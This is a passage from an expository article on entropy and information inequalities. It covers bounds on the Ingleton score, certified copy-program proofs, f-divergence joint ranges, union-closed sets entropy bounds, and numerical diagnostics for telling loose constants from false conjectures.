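−Ing / [H(A,B,C) + H(A,B,D) + H(C,D) − 2·H(A,B,C,D)].

For distributions that violate Ingleton's inequality, this score is at least as high as the ordinary score. The two scores are equal for the four-outcome distribution because C and D determine A and B, and any three of the variables determine the fourth, so there is nothing to remove.

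### Why direct searches missed these distributions

Boston and Nan used the transformed score as the objective of the search. With this change, binary variables are already enough to beat the four-atom conjecture. The best binary distribution they found has a transformed score of 0.09104. Its ordinary score, calculated from the probabilities they print, is only 0.0745:

| Distribution | Ordinary score | Transformed score |
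|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes | 0.0894 | 0.0894 |
| Boston and Nan's best with binary variables | 0.0745 | 0.0910 |
| Matúš and Csirmaz's 40 outcomes | 0.0783 | 0.0924 |

Earlier searches over binary variables therefore included this distribution. They did not return it because they maximised the ordinary score, on which the four-outcome distribution is clearly better. More starting points or more precise arithmetic would not have helped.

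A search for the ordinary score could in principle find a distribution close to the limit, but the construction approaches it through many repetitions, which require enormous numbers of values. After their enumeration up to seven outcomes, Liu and Walsh concluded that any distribution that beats the conjecture directly would need a large support. Alam and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the search for an explicit distribution was still under way.

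Matúš and Csirmaz had found their example by transforming distributions before comparing them. They proved that the search for M can be confined to a three-dimensional body, and mapped each distribution to a point in it. Their programs generated over five million points from variables with at most 11 values.

Boston and Nan reached a score of 0.0925000777, the highest known, using four values per variable. They found 82,944 separate maxima with this score, all related by symmetries that preserve it, such as renaming the values of a variable or swapping A and B. Sixteen of these symmetries leave the best distribution unchanged, so its 256 probabilities take at most 20 different values.

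Boston and Nan then tried eight values per variable, which means 4,096 probabilities. To make the search manageable, they took each of the 255 essentially different symmetries of order two (those that cancel out when applied twice) and searched only distributions with that symmetry. About 100 of the 255 cases led back to the binary maximum, spread over more outcomes. A few runs reached 0.0925000777, and many millions of searches found nothing higher. They suggest that either a "256-Atom Conjecture" should replace the old one or the true maxima are extremely hard to find.

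They also searched for violations among finite groups, where the joint entropies come from the sizes of subgroups. The smallest group that violates the inequality is the group of all permutations of five objects, which has 120 elements. For this group, −Ing is log₂(16/15), or 0.093 bits, and the joint entropy is log₂ 120, or 6.907 bits, so the score is 0.0135. After several years of computation, the best score among the small groups they list was 0.0529, from a group with 3,136 elements. Scores from large enough groups can come arbitrarily close to M, but these small groups score lower than the "and" and "or" example.

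### Upper bounds by hand

The simplest upper bound on M uses only Shannon-type inequalities and fits on a few lines. Let

K₁ = I(B;C|A) + I(A;C|B) + I(A;B|C),

and let K₂ be the same sum with D in place of C. Write K = K₁ + K₂ and

L = I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

Expanding everything into joint entropies confirms that

H(A,B,C,D) + 4·Ing = K + 2L + I(C;D) + 3·I(A;B|C,D) + P,

where P is the total private information of the four variables. Every term on the right is non-negative, so −Ing ≤ ¼·H(A,B,C,D) and M ≤ 1/4. Shannon-type inequalities cannot prove anything better, because the vector that the linear program returned for Ingleton's inequality has −Ing = 1 and a joint entropy of 4.

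The Zhang–Yeung inequality, Ing + K₁ ≥ 0, improves this bound to 1/6. Swapping C and D gives Ing + K₂ ≥ 0, and adding the two inequalities gives K ≥ −2·Ing. The identity then gives H(A,B,C,D) + 4·Ing ≥ −2·Ing, or −Ing ≤ H(A,B,C,D)/6.

Dougherty and colleagues used more copy steps to produce a catalogue of 214 inequalities. They measured their progress by the bound on M:

| New variables in the copy steps | Upper bound on M |
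|---|---|
| 0 (Shannon-type only) | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 1 (Zhang–Yeung) | 1/6 ≈ 0.1667 |
| 2 | 1/6 ≈ 0.1667 |
| 3 | 7/44 ≈ 0.1591 |
| 4, in at most three steps | 3/19 ≈ 0.1579 |

They considered this progress slow and thought proving the four-atom conjecture would probably take new techniques. The conjecture turned out to be false.

### From 3/19 to 5/32

The bound of 3/19 stood until October 2026, although the inequalities needed to improve it had been published in 2013. *Using multiobjective optimization to map the entropy region of four random variables* (Csirmaz, 2013) automated the search for consequences of copy steps. A fixed list of copy steps, called a copy program, leads to a large linear program. Csirmaz's algorithm finds all the strongest inequalities in A, B, C and D that follow from it. Running the algorithm on 133 copy programs from the earlier work and on some larger ones raised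 the number of known inequalities from 214 to more than 470.

Chang (2026), in *Improved Bounds on the Ingleton Score of Four Random Variables*, noticed that two of the published inequalities together imply M ≤ 5/32. They are

2·Ing + 2·I(A;B|C) + 2·I(A;C|B) + I(B;C|A) + 3·I(C;D|A) ≥ 0,

2·Ing + I(A;B|C) + 3·I(A;C|B) + I(B;C|A) + 3·I(C;D|A) ≥ 0.

Dougherty and colleagues had published the one that starts with 2·I(A;B|C), and Csirmaz's catalogue contains both. Each has four versions, because we can swap A with B, C with D, or both. Adding all the versions, with double weight on those of the inequality from Dougherty and colleagues, gives

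24·Ing + 10K + 18L ≥ 0.

So K + 1.8L is at least −2.4·Ing, and K + 2L is at least as large as K + 1.8L. Substituting this bound into the identity gives H(A,B,C,D) ≥ −6.4·Ing, or M ≤ 1/6.4 = 5/32.

Each inequality alone, even with all four of its versions, gives only 1/6, the same as Zhang–Yeung. One puts too much weight on I(A;B|C) and the other too much on I(A;C|B), and the two-to-one mixture balances them.

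Chang then determined the best bound that each published catalogue can give:

| Catalogue | Inequalities | Best upper bound on M |
|---|---|---|
| Dougherty and colleagues, 2011 | 214 | 3/19 ≈ 0.15789 |
| Csirmaz, 2016 | 264 | 59/376 ≈ 0.15691 |
| Csirmaz, 2013 | 435 | 5/32 = 0.15625 |
| All three | 913 | 5/32 = 0.15625 |

To show that all three catalogues together cannot get below 5/32, Chang exhibits a vector that satisfies every inequality in them and has a score of exactly 5/32. Its entries are

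- 9/16 for A and for B, and 1/2 for C and for D
- 27/32 for the pair A,B
- 25/32 for each of the pairs A,C, A,D, B,C and B,D
- 1 for the pair C,D, for every triple and for all four variables.

Then Ing = 27/32 + 4·25/32 − 2·9/16 − 3 = −5/32. Checking it against the catalogues means testing 21,940 inequalities, including every renaming of the variables. The calculations use exact fractions, so rounding error can't affect the result.

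A catalogue entry is only one consequence of a copy program, so the whole program can be stronger. For example, the copy program behind the second inequality above gives 5/32 by itself if the copies stay in the linear program. Chang therefore also tested the 213 different copy programs that occur in the catalogues, each in four versions. The linear programs included extra equations expressing that a copy and its original are interchangeable. In each of the 852 cases, Chang found exact values, consistent with the same vector, for all the additional joint entropies. No known copy program could improve on 5/32, even in combination with the others.

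### A new copy program and its certificate

A better bound needed a new copy program. Chang searched systematically through small changes to the known ones, adding, deleting or changing one step at a time. The successful program has four steps:

1. Copy B and D together, holding A and C fixed. Call the copies R and S.
2. Copy C and D together, holding A, B and S fixed. Call the copies T and U.
3. Copy B, holding A, C, R, S and T fixed. Call the copy V.
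4. Copy B again, holding C, R, S, T and V fixed. Call the copy W.

The first three steps are the program behind the second inequality, and the fourth is new. With six copies there are ten variables and 1,023 joint entropies. Chang used four versions of the program at once, again swapping A with B and C with D. The versions share only the 15 joint entropies of A, B, C and D, so the linear program has 4·1,023 − 3·15 = 4,047 unknowns. Its answer is

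M ≤ 19/124 ≈ 0.15323.

Csirmaz had warned that linear programs built from copy steps are numerically ill-posed, because their constraints depend on each other in many hidden ways. A bound that rests on a solver's decimals would therefore be open to doubt. Chang's proof is instead a list of fractions: non-negative multipliers for 1,862 elemental inequalities, and multipliers of either sign for 380 of the copy equations. The weighted sum of these inequalities and equations must equal

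Ing + (19/124)·H(A,B,C,D)

in all 4,047 coefficients. A short program checks this with Python's built-in fractions and needs no solver.

Chang used ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and Anthropic's Claude to search the literature, derive the combination behind 5/32, search through copy programs, write the checking code and draft the paper. Anyone can run the exact check or write their own, so the proof does not depend on how reliable these systems are.

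Farnamfar used the same kind of certificate for the entropies of sums and differences. One of the proofs uses a library of 72 auxiliary inequalities, 62 from Matúš's infinite family and ten from Dougherty and colleagues. Each has its own copy steps and multipliers, which the checking program verifies before it accepts the main proof.

### What the remaining interval shows

M lies between 0.0925000777 and 0.153226, so the inequality −Ing ≤ C·H(A,B,C,D) is false for C = 0.0925 and true for C = 0.1533. Nobody knows whether it is true for C = 0.1. The upper bound is about 1.66 times the lower one.

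Millions of searches have failed to beat a score of 0.0925, but this does not establish that M is close to that value. The four-atom conjecture had the same kind of support until a search with a different objective refuted it, even for binary variables. Boston and Nan's searches with eight values also covered only distributions with a chosen symmetry. A distribution with less symmetry or more values could still have a higher score.

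The upper bound of 19/124 may be too high. Chang gives a vector with this score that satisfies all the constraints from the catalogues, the 852 earlier cases and the new program. This proves that these constraints cannot give a smaller upper bound, but the vector may not be a limit of entropy vectors. The vector with a score of 5/32 also satisfied every constraint known before the new program, and we now know that no distributions approach it. To lower the upper bound, someone has to find a valid inequality that rules out Chang's vector. Showing that 19/124 is the best constant would require finding distributions whose scores approach it.

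The slow progress since Zhang and Yeung is hard to interpret too. Lowering the bound from 1/6 to 19/124 closed only about 18% of the distance between 1/6 and the best known score, 0.0925. The copy programs tried so far may be too small to get close to M, or M may be well above 0.0925. Copy steps may also be unable to bring the bound down to M, since nobody has shown that they are enough to prove every true inequality.

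## When a finite search can settle the best constant

For some inequalities, a theorem limits how many outcomes the variables need in the worst case. The search then has only a few parameters, and a careful computation over all their values can prove the best constant. A search for the largest violation of Ingleton's inequality has no such limit, because the variables can always take more values.

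### Comparing two divergences

The best-understood case is an inequality between two f-divergences. An f-divergence is built from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)).

The choice f(t) = t·log t gives the KL divergence, f(t) = ½|t−1| gives total variation, and f(t) = t² − 1 gives the chi-squared divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also an f-divergence.

The joint range of two f-divergences is the set of all points (D_f(P||Q), D_g(P||Q)) as P and Q vary. Harremoës and Vajda (2010), in *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range*, proved that it is the convex hull of the points given by pairs of two-outcome distributions, so every point in it is a weighted average of those points.

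To see why, suppose that Q gives every outcome a positive probability. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) then has mean 1 under Q. Any random variable with mean 1 and finitely many values is a mixture of random variables that each have mean 1 and take at most two values. Each of these corresponds to a pair of coins, and both divergences between P and Q are averages of the corresponding divergences between the paired coins, with the same weights as the mixture.

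If D_f ≤ C·D_g holds at two coin points, it also holds at any average of them. So checking coins is enough, as in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, which leaves only two parameters in the search for the best C, the two probabilities of heads.

A search over pairs of coins cannot answer every question about two divergences. It correctly finds the constant 1 in the inequality JS ≤ TV between Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) and total variation (TV), but it gets the upper boundary of their joint range wrong. At a total variation of ½, the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence for a pair of coins is 0.311 bits, but the three-outcome distributions P = (½, 0, ½) and Q = (0, ½, ½) reach 0.5 bits. Their point (TV, JS) = (½, ½) is halfway between two points that coins can reach, (0, 0) for identical coins and (1, 1) for coins that always land on opposite sides.

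Guntuboyina, Saha and Schiebinger extended the result to several divergences in *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013). For m divergences, pairs of distributions on m + 2 outcomes produce every point of the joint range. This number fits Carathéodory's theorem, by which any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. An outcome with ratio t contributes the m + 1 numbers t, f₁(t), …, f_m(t), so d = m + 1 and m + 2 outcomes are enough. A search over three divergences therefore needs only five outcomes, which gives eight free parameters.

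A search can be inconclusive even when the search space is small. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) checks a known inequality by plotting a joint range with mathematical software. The theorem guarantees that the plot leaves out no larger distributions, but it still shows only the points the program computed.

### Auxiliary variables

Carathéodory's theorem also limits how many values an auxiliary variable U needs when the researcher may choose U separately for each joint distribution of the observed variables X and Y. Choosing U means writing that joint distribution as a weighted average of conditional distributions, one for each value of U. Quantities such as H(X|U) and I(X;Y|U) are averages with the same weights.

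If X takes a values and Y takes b, then ab − 1 probabilities fix their joint distribution. If we also want to preserve k averages such as H(X|U), we are averaging points in ab − 1 + k dimensions, so U needs at most ab + k values.

In Wyner's common information, X and Y must be independent given U. If X and Y are bits, five values of U are enough, because we only have to preserve three probabilities and H(X,Y|U). Independence adds no further constraint, since it holds for each value of U separately.

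The same limit applies when minimizing H(U), even though H(U) is not an average of this kind. With the other quantities fixed, H(U) is a concave function of the weights, so its minimum is at a corner of the allowed region, where at most ab + k weights are positive.

Finding the best U can still take a very long time. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) covers both this quantity and the smallest H(U) under the same independence condition. NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute either one in time polynomial in the input size.

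For an inequality that should hold for all X and Y, the larger problem is that the argument doesn't limit a and b, the numbers of values X and Y can take. If each takes ten values, their joint distribution has 99 free parameters and U may need more than 100 values. Even a complete search of that space would not settle the case of eleven values. The f-divergences avoid this problem because merging two outcomes with the same ratio P(x)/Q(x) leaves every f-divergence unchanged, whereas merging two values of X generally changes its entropy.

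### An entropy inequality about unions of sets

Some problems reduce to an inequality in one or two numbers, and a computer can then check every case. A well-known example comes from the union-closed sets conjecture. A family of sets is union-closed if the union of any two members is also a member. Peter Frankl conjectured in 1979 that every finite union-closed family with at least one nonempty set has an element that belongs to at least half of the members. In the family ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,2}, the elements 1 and 2 each belong to exactly half of the members.

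In 2022, Justin Gilmer gave the first proof of this for a fixed fraction, 1%. *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) outlines the argument. If two members A and B are chosen independently and uniformly at random, their union is also a member. The uniform distribution has the most entropy of any distribution on the family, so H(A∪B) ≤ H(A). But if every element were rare, the union would have more entropy than A, a contradiction.

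To find out how rare is too rare, we reveal the sets one element at a time. Given what we have seen so far, suppose that the next element is missing from A with probability x and from B with probability y. It is then missing from the union with probability xy. As before, h(x) is the entropy of a coin with probability x of heads. Write φ for the golden ratio, (1+√5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The inequality we need is

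h(xy) ≥ (φ/2)·[x·h(y) + y·h(x)].

Averaging over A and B and adding up the elements gives H(A∪B) ≥ φ·(1−p)·H(A), where p is the frequency of the most common element. Since H(A∪B) ≤ H(A), we get φ·(1−p) ≤ 1, and so p ≥ 1 − 1/φ ≈ 0.381966. Several groups reached this bound soon after Gilmer's paper. According to Ho (2026), in *A generalization of Boppana's entropy inequality*, they all relied on the case x = y:

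h(x²) ≥ φ·x·h(x).

The ratio of h(x²) to x·h(x) must therefore never fall below φ.

| x | h(x²)/(x·h(x)) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.823 |
| 0.1 | 1.723 |
| 0.5 | 1.6226 |
| 0.618 | 1.6180 |
| 0.7 | 1.6205 |
| 0.9 | 1.662 |
| 0.99 | 1.761 |

When x = 1/φ, we have x² = 1 − x, so h(x²) = h(x) and the ratio is 1/x = φ. Therefore, no constant larger than φ can work.

### Turning a numerical minimum into a proof

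A program that tests x = 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 finds its smallest ratio at x = 0.62, where it is 1.6180353, just above φ ≈ 1.6180340. The ratio could still fall below φ between two grid points, so a proof has to cover whole intervals.

In *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families*, Jiang (2026) explains how to do this for a harder inequality. The program uses interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with an interval certain to contain it. After each operation, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding errors can widen the interval but never exclude the true value.

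We can apply it to f(x) = h(x²) − φ·x·h(x), in bits, on the interval from 0.80 to 0.81. Here h(x²) is at least 0.928 and φ·x·h(x) is at most 0.947, so f is at least −0.019. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't show whether f is nonnegative on the interval. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest value of one term with the largest value of the other, although they occur at different x.

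A bound on the slope works better. At the midpoint, f(0.805) is about 0.0087. Interval arithmetic shows that the slope of f stays between −0.09 and 0.28 on the whole interval. No point is more than 0.005 from the midpoint, so f can fall at most 0.28 × 0.005 = 0.0014 below its midpoint value. This keeps f above 0.007 on the whole interval, so the interval passes. When an interval fails this test too, the program cuts it in half and tests both halves. The proof is complete once every piece has passed.

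This procedure cannot finish near x = 0, x = 1/φ and x = 1, because f is zero at those points and so has no positive lower bound around them. Near 1/φ, we can use the second derivative instead, because algebra shows that f and its slope are both exactly zero at 1/φ. The second derivative there is about 0.28 in nats, and interval arithmetic can confirm that it stays positive nearby. The graph of f then curves upwards from zero, so f is not negative in that neighbourhood.

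At x = 0 there is the further difficulty that h has infinite slope, so a slope bound is useless. A direct estimate replaces it. In nats,

h(x²) ≥ 2x²·ln(1/x) and x·h(x) ≤ x²·ln(1/x) + x².

Therefore f(x) ≥ x²·[(2−φ)·ln(1/x) − φ], which is positive for every x up to 0.014. A similar estimate works near x = 1. This leaves a finite number of intervals on which f is strictly positive, and the program can check those.

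### Proofs by hand and in Lean

This inequality also has short proofs that don't need a computer. Ravi Boppana gives one in *A Useful Inequality for the Binary Entropy Function* (2023). The third derivative of f is a cubic polynomial divided by x(1−x²)², and the signs of the cubic's coefficients show that it has at most two nonnegative roots. The derivative of a smooth function has a root between any two roots of the function. We already know that f has double roots at 0 and 1/φ and a single root at 1. If f had one more root between 0 and 1, its third derivative would have at least three roots there, but it has at most two. So f never changes sign between 0 and 1, and because f(0.5) is positive (about 0.002 bits), f is nonnegative on the whole interval.

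Ho works with the ratio instead. Setting its derivative to zero and simplifying gives U(x) = U(x²), where

U(x) = ln(x)·ln(1−x)/h(x).

This function is symmetric around ½ and strictly decreasing up to ½, so it takes equal values only at x and 1 − x. Since x² does not equal x, x² must equal 1 − x, and the only solution is x = 1/φ. The ratio tends to 2 at both ends of the interval, so this single stationary point is the minimum.

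The same argument proves a conjecture by Raphael Yuster about unions of k sets, in which x^k replaces x². Yuster had proved it for k = 3 and 4, and he and Yashfe later proved it for whole numbers up to 20. Ho's proof covers every real k > 1. GPT-5.2 Pro helped find key steps, and Ho used two other AI systems to formalise the result in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

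### Beyond 0.382

The constant φ is the best possible in the entropy inequality, but the resulting bound of 0.381966 on the frequency can be improved. Will Sawin suggested making A and B depend on each other, which can increase the entropy of their union. Yu and Cambie used this idea to reach about 0.38235. Jingbo Liu then introduced a wider class of dependent samples that, based on a numerical optimisation, could give 0.382709.

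In September 2026, Jiang proved a bound of 0.38288525 by combining independent samples with a version of Liu's. In the dependent version, A and B share a new random number at each element, but each of them is still uniform on the family. A chosen function ψ provides a lower bound, ψ(x)·ψ(y), on the entropy that the element adds to the union. The inequality to prove is

2m·[w·h(xy) + (1−w)·ψ(x)·ψ(y)] ≥ x·h(y) + y·h(x),

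where w is the weight on independent samples. It implies that some element belongs to at least a fraction 1 − m of the members. Setting w = 1 and m = 1/φ gives back the earlier inequality.

A month later, Costa and Sadhu (2026), in *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture*, proved Liu's value and then raised the bound slightly further, to 0.3828852549667978. They deal with the edges by hand, and the program divides the remaining rectangle into 681 boxes. The slope test settles 666 of them, with a smallest margin of only about 0.00000005. The other 15 lie near a point where the two sides are almost equal, and there the second derivatives show that the difference between the sides is convex. Both papers acknowledge help from OpenAI's models.

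Further searching for a better ψ or w would gain almost nothing. Letting y go to 1 in the inequality shows that m·w must be at least ½. Setting x = y = q, and using the fact that ψ(q)² is at most 1 bit, then gives

1 − m ≤ ½ − q·h(q) + ½·h(q²)

for every q. At q ≈ 0.6909 the right side is about 0.38288526, which is only 0.000000005 above Costa and Sadhu's bound. They also show that a broader form of the method cannot get past 0.40037. These ceilings apply to the method and leave open how large the true constant is.

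Costa and Sadhu still described the conjecture as open in October 2026, so the best constant is known only to lie between 0.38288 and ½. It cannot be larger than ½, because the only element in the family {∅, {1}} belongs to exactly half of its sets.

A natural generalisation of the conjecture is false for every positive constant. Each set gets a weight, with weight zero for the empty set, and the union of two sets must weigh at least as much as the lighter of them. Under the generalisation, some element would always belong to sets that together carry a fixed fraction of the total weight. In *The weighted union-set conjecture is false*, Wang (2026) builds weights from a chain of r nested union-closed families so that the sets containing any given element carry less than 2/r of the total weight, or less than 2% when r = 100.

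## Telling a loose constant from a false conjecture

Suppose a researcher is testing whether A(P) ≤ 10·B(P) for every P, and the largest ratio A/B that the search finds is 4. If the inequality has been proved, either the constant 10 is loose or the search has missed distributions with ratios closer to 10. Without a proof, the inequality may also be false, because the ratio may be 50 at distributions the search never reached. If the search finds a ratio of 12 instead, the constant 10 is too small, but 15 may still work.

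Sometimes no constant works because the inequality has the wrong form. A then goes to zero more slowly than B, and an extra logarithm or a different exponent can make the inequality true. In worse cases A stays large while B goes to zero. For example, the random line and parabola share almost 1 bit even when the mutual information between their common points is tiny.

One search cannot separate these cases. The researcher has to repeat it with different limits and see how the largest ratio changes. These are the typical patterns:

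| Explanation | More values per variable | Smaller probabilities allowed | More random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant is loose | Levels off below the constant | Levels off below the constant | No change |
| The search is too weak | Jumps irregularly or falls | Jumps irregularly or falls | Keeps rising |
| A logarithm is missing | May rise by a fixed amount per factor of ten | Rises by a fixed amount per factor of ten | No change |
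| The exponent is wrong | May not change | Grows by a fixed factor per factor of ten | No change |
| A stays large as B vanishes | May grow without limit | May grow without limit | No change |

If the largest value found falls when the search moves to a larger space, the search has missed the true maximum there. The larger space contains every distribution in the smaller one, so its true maximum cannot be lower.

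Confusing a sum with a maximum is a milder mistake, because with two terms it changes the best constant by at most a factor of 2. For example, the best constant in H(X,Y) ≤ C·[H(X) + H(Y)] is 1, while the best constant in H(X,Y) ≤ C·max{H(X), H(Y)} is 2, which two independent fair bits attain. This mistake therefore cannot explain a ratio that keeps growing.

### An inequality that fails slowly

Two distributions that are close in total variation should have similar entropies. A natural guess is

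|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ C·TV(P,Q).

Let P = (1−t, t) and Q = (1, 0). Then TV = t and H(Q) = 0, so the ratio of the two sides is H(P)/t.

| t | Entropy difference (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 3.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0560 | 5.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.00791 | 7.91 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000148 | 14.8 |

For small t, the ratio is close to ln(1/t) + 1. It grows by about 2.3 each time t shrinks by a factor of ten, so it eventually exceeds any constant. But with C = 100, the inequality fails for this pair only when t is below about 10⁻⁴³.

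Every restart of a search over two-outcome distributions with t ≥ 0.001 would return the same constant, near 8. If the program also kept the probabilities in Q above 0.001, the constant would be 6.9. Someone who had conjectured C = 10 would conclude that the inequality was true and the constant slightly loose.

The ratio also grows with the number of outcomes. If P spreads the probability t evenly over d − 1 outcomes, the ratio is larger than in the two-outcome case by ln(d − 1). At t = 0.01, it is 5.60 for two outcomes, 7.90 for 11 and 10.2 for 101.

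The correct form includes both logarithms. Write T for the total variation and h(T) for the entropy of a coin with probability T of heads. For distributions on d outcomes with T ≤ 1 − 1/d,

|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ T·ln(d−1) + h(T) ≤ T·[ln(1/T) + 1 + ln(d−1)].

The bound T·ln(d−1) + h(T) is the best possible for every such T, because the distributions above attain it. The bound also shows why d has to be fixed. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (Sason, 2012) points out that with infinitely many outcomes, total variation alone gives no bound. For example, spreading a probability of 0.01 over e¹⁰⁰ outcomes changes the entropy by 1.06 nats.

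By comparison, an older inequality by Mark Fannes has a loose constant. For two outcomes and small T, it is |H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ 2T·ln(1/T). The bound is 1.42 times the largest possible difference at T = 0.1, 1.64 times at 0.01 and 1.87 times at 0.000001. This ratio approaches 2 as T shrinks but never exceeds it, so the logarithmic factor is correct and only the constant is too large.

In *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy*, Audenaert noticed the gap on a scatter plot. Fannes had proved the inequality for quantum states, which include ordinary distributions as a special case. Audenaert generated 20,000 random pairs of states of the smallest quantum system and plotted the entropy difference against the distance. All the points lay well below Fannes' curve. This led to a proof of the sharp bound, which closely follows the upper edge of the points.

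### Plotting the ratio and fitting an exponent

The simplest test is to run the search with several lower limits on the probabilities, such as 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and plot the largest ratio against the limit, with the limit on a logarithmic axis. If some constant is valid, the curve flattens as the limit falls. If the inequality is missing a logarithm, the plot is a straight line, and if an exponent is wrong, the curve bends sharply upwards.

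The line can be hard to see if its slope is small. Boege studied

Ing + λ·[I(A;C|B) + I(A;D|B)] ≥ 0,

where Ing is the Ingleton expression. In one family of distributions on six outcomes, one probability is ε and the others are close to or exactly 1/5. The inequality then requires λ to be at least about (1 − ln(30ε))/(2·ln 3).

| ε | Smallest λ that works |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 |
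| 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 11.5 |

The required λ rises by only about 1 per factor of ten, so over a short range an unreliable optimiser could hide the trend. The violations also become very small. At ε = 10⁻¹², Ing is about −2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats, which many programs would treat as zero.

It also matters which ratio the researcher plots. *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (2012) considers the claim

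I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + λ·[I(A;B|C) + H(C|A,B)].

In its counterexample, I(C;D) and I(A;B) both tend to 1 bit as ε goes to zero, so the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 and nothing looks wrong. But I(C;D) exceeds I(A;B) by about 2ε bits, while the bracket is only of order ε², so the λ needed to cover the difference grows without limit. To see this, the researcher has to move every term without λ to the left and divide by the bracket.

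Fitting an exponent helps distinguish a missing logarithm from a wrong power. For example, the claim TV ≤ C·D, where D is the KL divergence, is false. For a coin with probabilities ½ ± t and a fair coin, reducing t from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces TV by a factor of 10 and D by a factor of 100.7. The fitted exponent is log 10/log 100.7, or 0.499. This suggests replacing D with its square root, which gives Pinsker's inequality, stated as TV ≤ √(D/2) in *Round Complexity of Common Randomness Generation* (2019). The same kind of fit would reveal the √ε errors that Matveev and Romashchenko found for Ingleton's inequality.

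For the entropy difference, the exponent changes with t. It is 0.76 between t = 0.1 and 0.01, 0.85 between 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.89 between 0.001 and 0.0001. It tends to 1 slowly, as is typical of t·log(1/t). A single fit over the whole range would give an exponent of about 0.8. For a fixed number of outcomes, the inequality |H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ C·TV^0.8 is true for some C, but it is far too weak when TV is tiny.

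A fit can fail to identify the form even with plenty of data. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026), which counts ways to place points on a grid with no three in a line, tested whether one term grows like n or like n·ln n. A formula that combined both put the coefficient of n·ln n hundreds of standard errors from zero, but it fitted the data too badly for that figure to mean anything. The long-run pattern seemed to begin only near n = 15, and ln n rises only from 2.7 to 3.7 between n = 15 and n = 40. One noisy run at n = 40, with an error bar three times too small, would have led to the rejection of all four candidate formulas.

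### More digits and symbolic limits

If the ratio grows as probabilities shrink, the researcher should recompute it with more digits. Growth caused by rounding errors will then disappear, but the growth in the entropy example is real and will remain. At t = 10⁻¹⁷, double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − t to 1 and gives a ratio of 39.1 instead of the correct 40.1.

Researchers can mistake a real counterexample for numerical error when it appears near the limits of precision, as happened with a counterexample to the claim about latent variables in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

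When the probabilities are fractions, exact arithmetic can remove any doubt about a violation. In Boege's exact counterexample to Ingleton's inequality, every probability is a multiple of 1/693, so multiplying the violation by 693 and taking the exponential gives a ratio of two whole numbers. The numerator has 5,193 digits and the denominator 5,191, so the ratio is greater than 1, which proves the violation without computing any logarithms.

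Computing with more digits still tests only one distribution at a time. To show that no constant works, the researcher needs a family of distributions and a limit, and the path of the optimiser can suggest one. In the entropy example, suppose the program maximises the ratio by gradient steps on θ, where t = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). For small t the slope of the ratio with respect to θ is close to −1, so with a step size of 0.01 every step raises the ratio by about 0.01. Starting from t = ½, the ratio reaches about 10 after 1,000 steps and about 20 after 2,000, so the reported constant depends mostly on when the program stops. Along the path, one probability shrinks towards zero and the rest hardly change, so the researcher can call that probability ε and work out the limit by algebra.

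Kaced and Romashchenko (2011), in *On essentially conditional information inequalities*, used such a limit to refute the conjecture that some constant κ makes

I(L;R) ≤ I(L;R|X) + I(L;R|Y) + κ·[I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|L)]

true for all distributions. The line and parabola refute it too, but they need many values, whereas binary variables are enough here. Let (X,Y,L,R) be (0,0,0,1), (0,1,0,0), (1,0,0,1) or (1,1,0,1) with probability (1−ε)/4 each, and (1,0,1,1) with probability ε. Every term on the right is zero except κ·I(X;Y). For small ε, I(L;R) is about 0.288ε nats and I(X;Y) is about ε²/2. So κ must be at least about 58 at ε = 0.01 and 576 at ε = 0.001, and comparing the powers of ε rules out every κ at once.

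Boege automated the search for such families. The program takes four binary variables and randomly divides their 16 joint probabilities into four groups. The probabilities in one group are equal, those in another are lower by ε, those in a third are a fixed multiple of ε, and the rest are zero. Computer algebra then expands both sides of the inequality for small ε, and the program checks whether the left side shrinks more slowly. This is how Boege found the family in which λ rises by about 1 per factor of ten. Finding a family where the ratio has a finite limit proves much less, because the ratio may still grow without limit along another family.

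### Planted counterexamples and special cases

A researcher can test the search itself by giving it a false inequality with a known counterexample. For two outcomes, |H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ 14·TV is false, but it fails only if one outcome has a probability below 0.0000023 under both distributions. If a program picks both distributions uniformly at random, each draw has at most about a one in a hundred billion chance of producing such a pair. If the search cannot find this violation, its failure to find one for a new conjecture is little evidence that the conjecture holds for probabilities near zero. If it does find the violation, that shows only that it can find failures of this kind. It may still miss a counterexample that needs ten values per variable.

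Solving a special case exactly can also reveal the right form of a bound. For two outcomes, the largest entropy difference at total variation T ≤ ½ is exactly h(T), so a logarithm of 1/T has to appear in the general bound. But this case doesn't reveal the term T·ln(d−1), where d is the number of outcomes, because that term is zero when d = 2. Extending the formula h(T) to three outcomes would therefore give a false inequality. Solving at least two special cases with different numbers of outcomes helps avoid this mistake.

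### Where loose constants come from

Most proofs of inequalities have several steps, each with its own slack. Even if each step is tight for some distribution, the final constant can be loose because the steps may be tight for different distributions.

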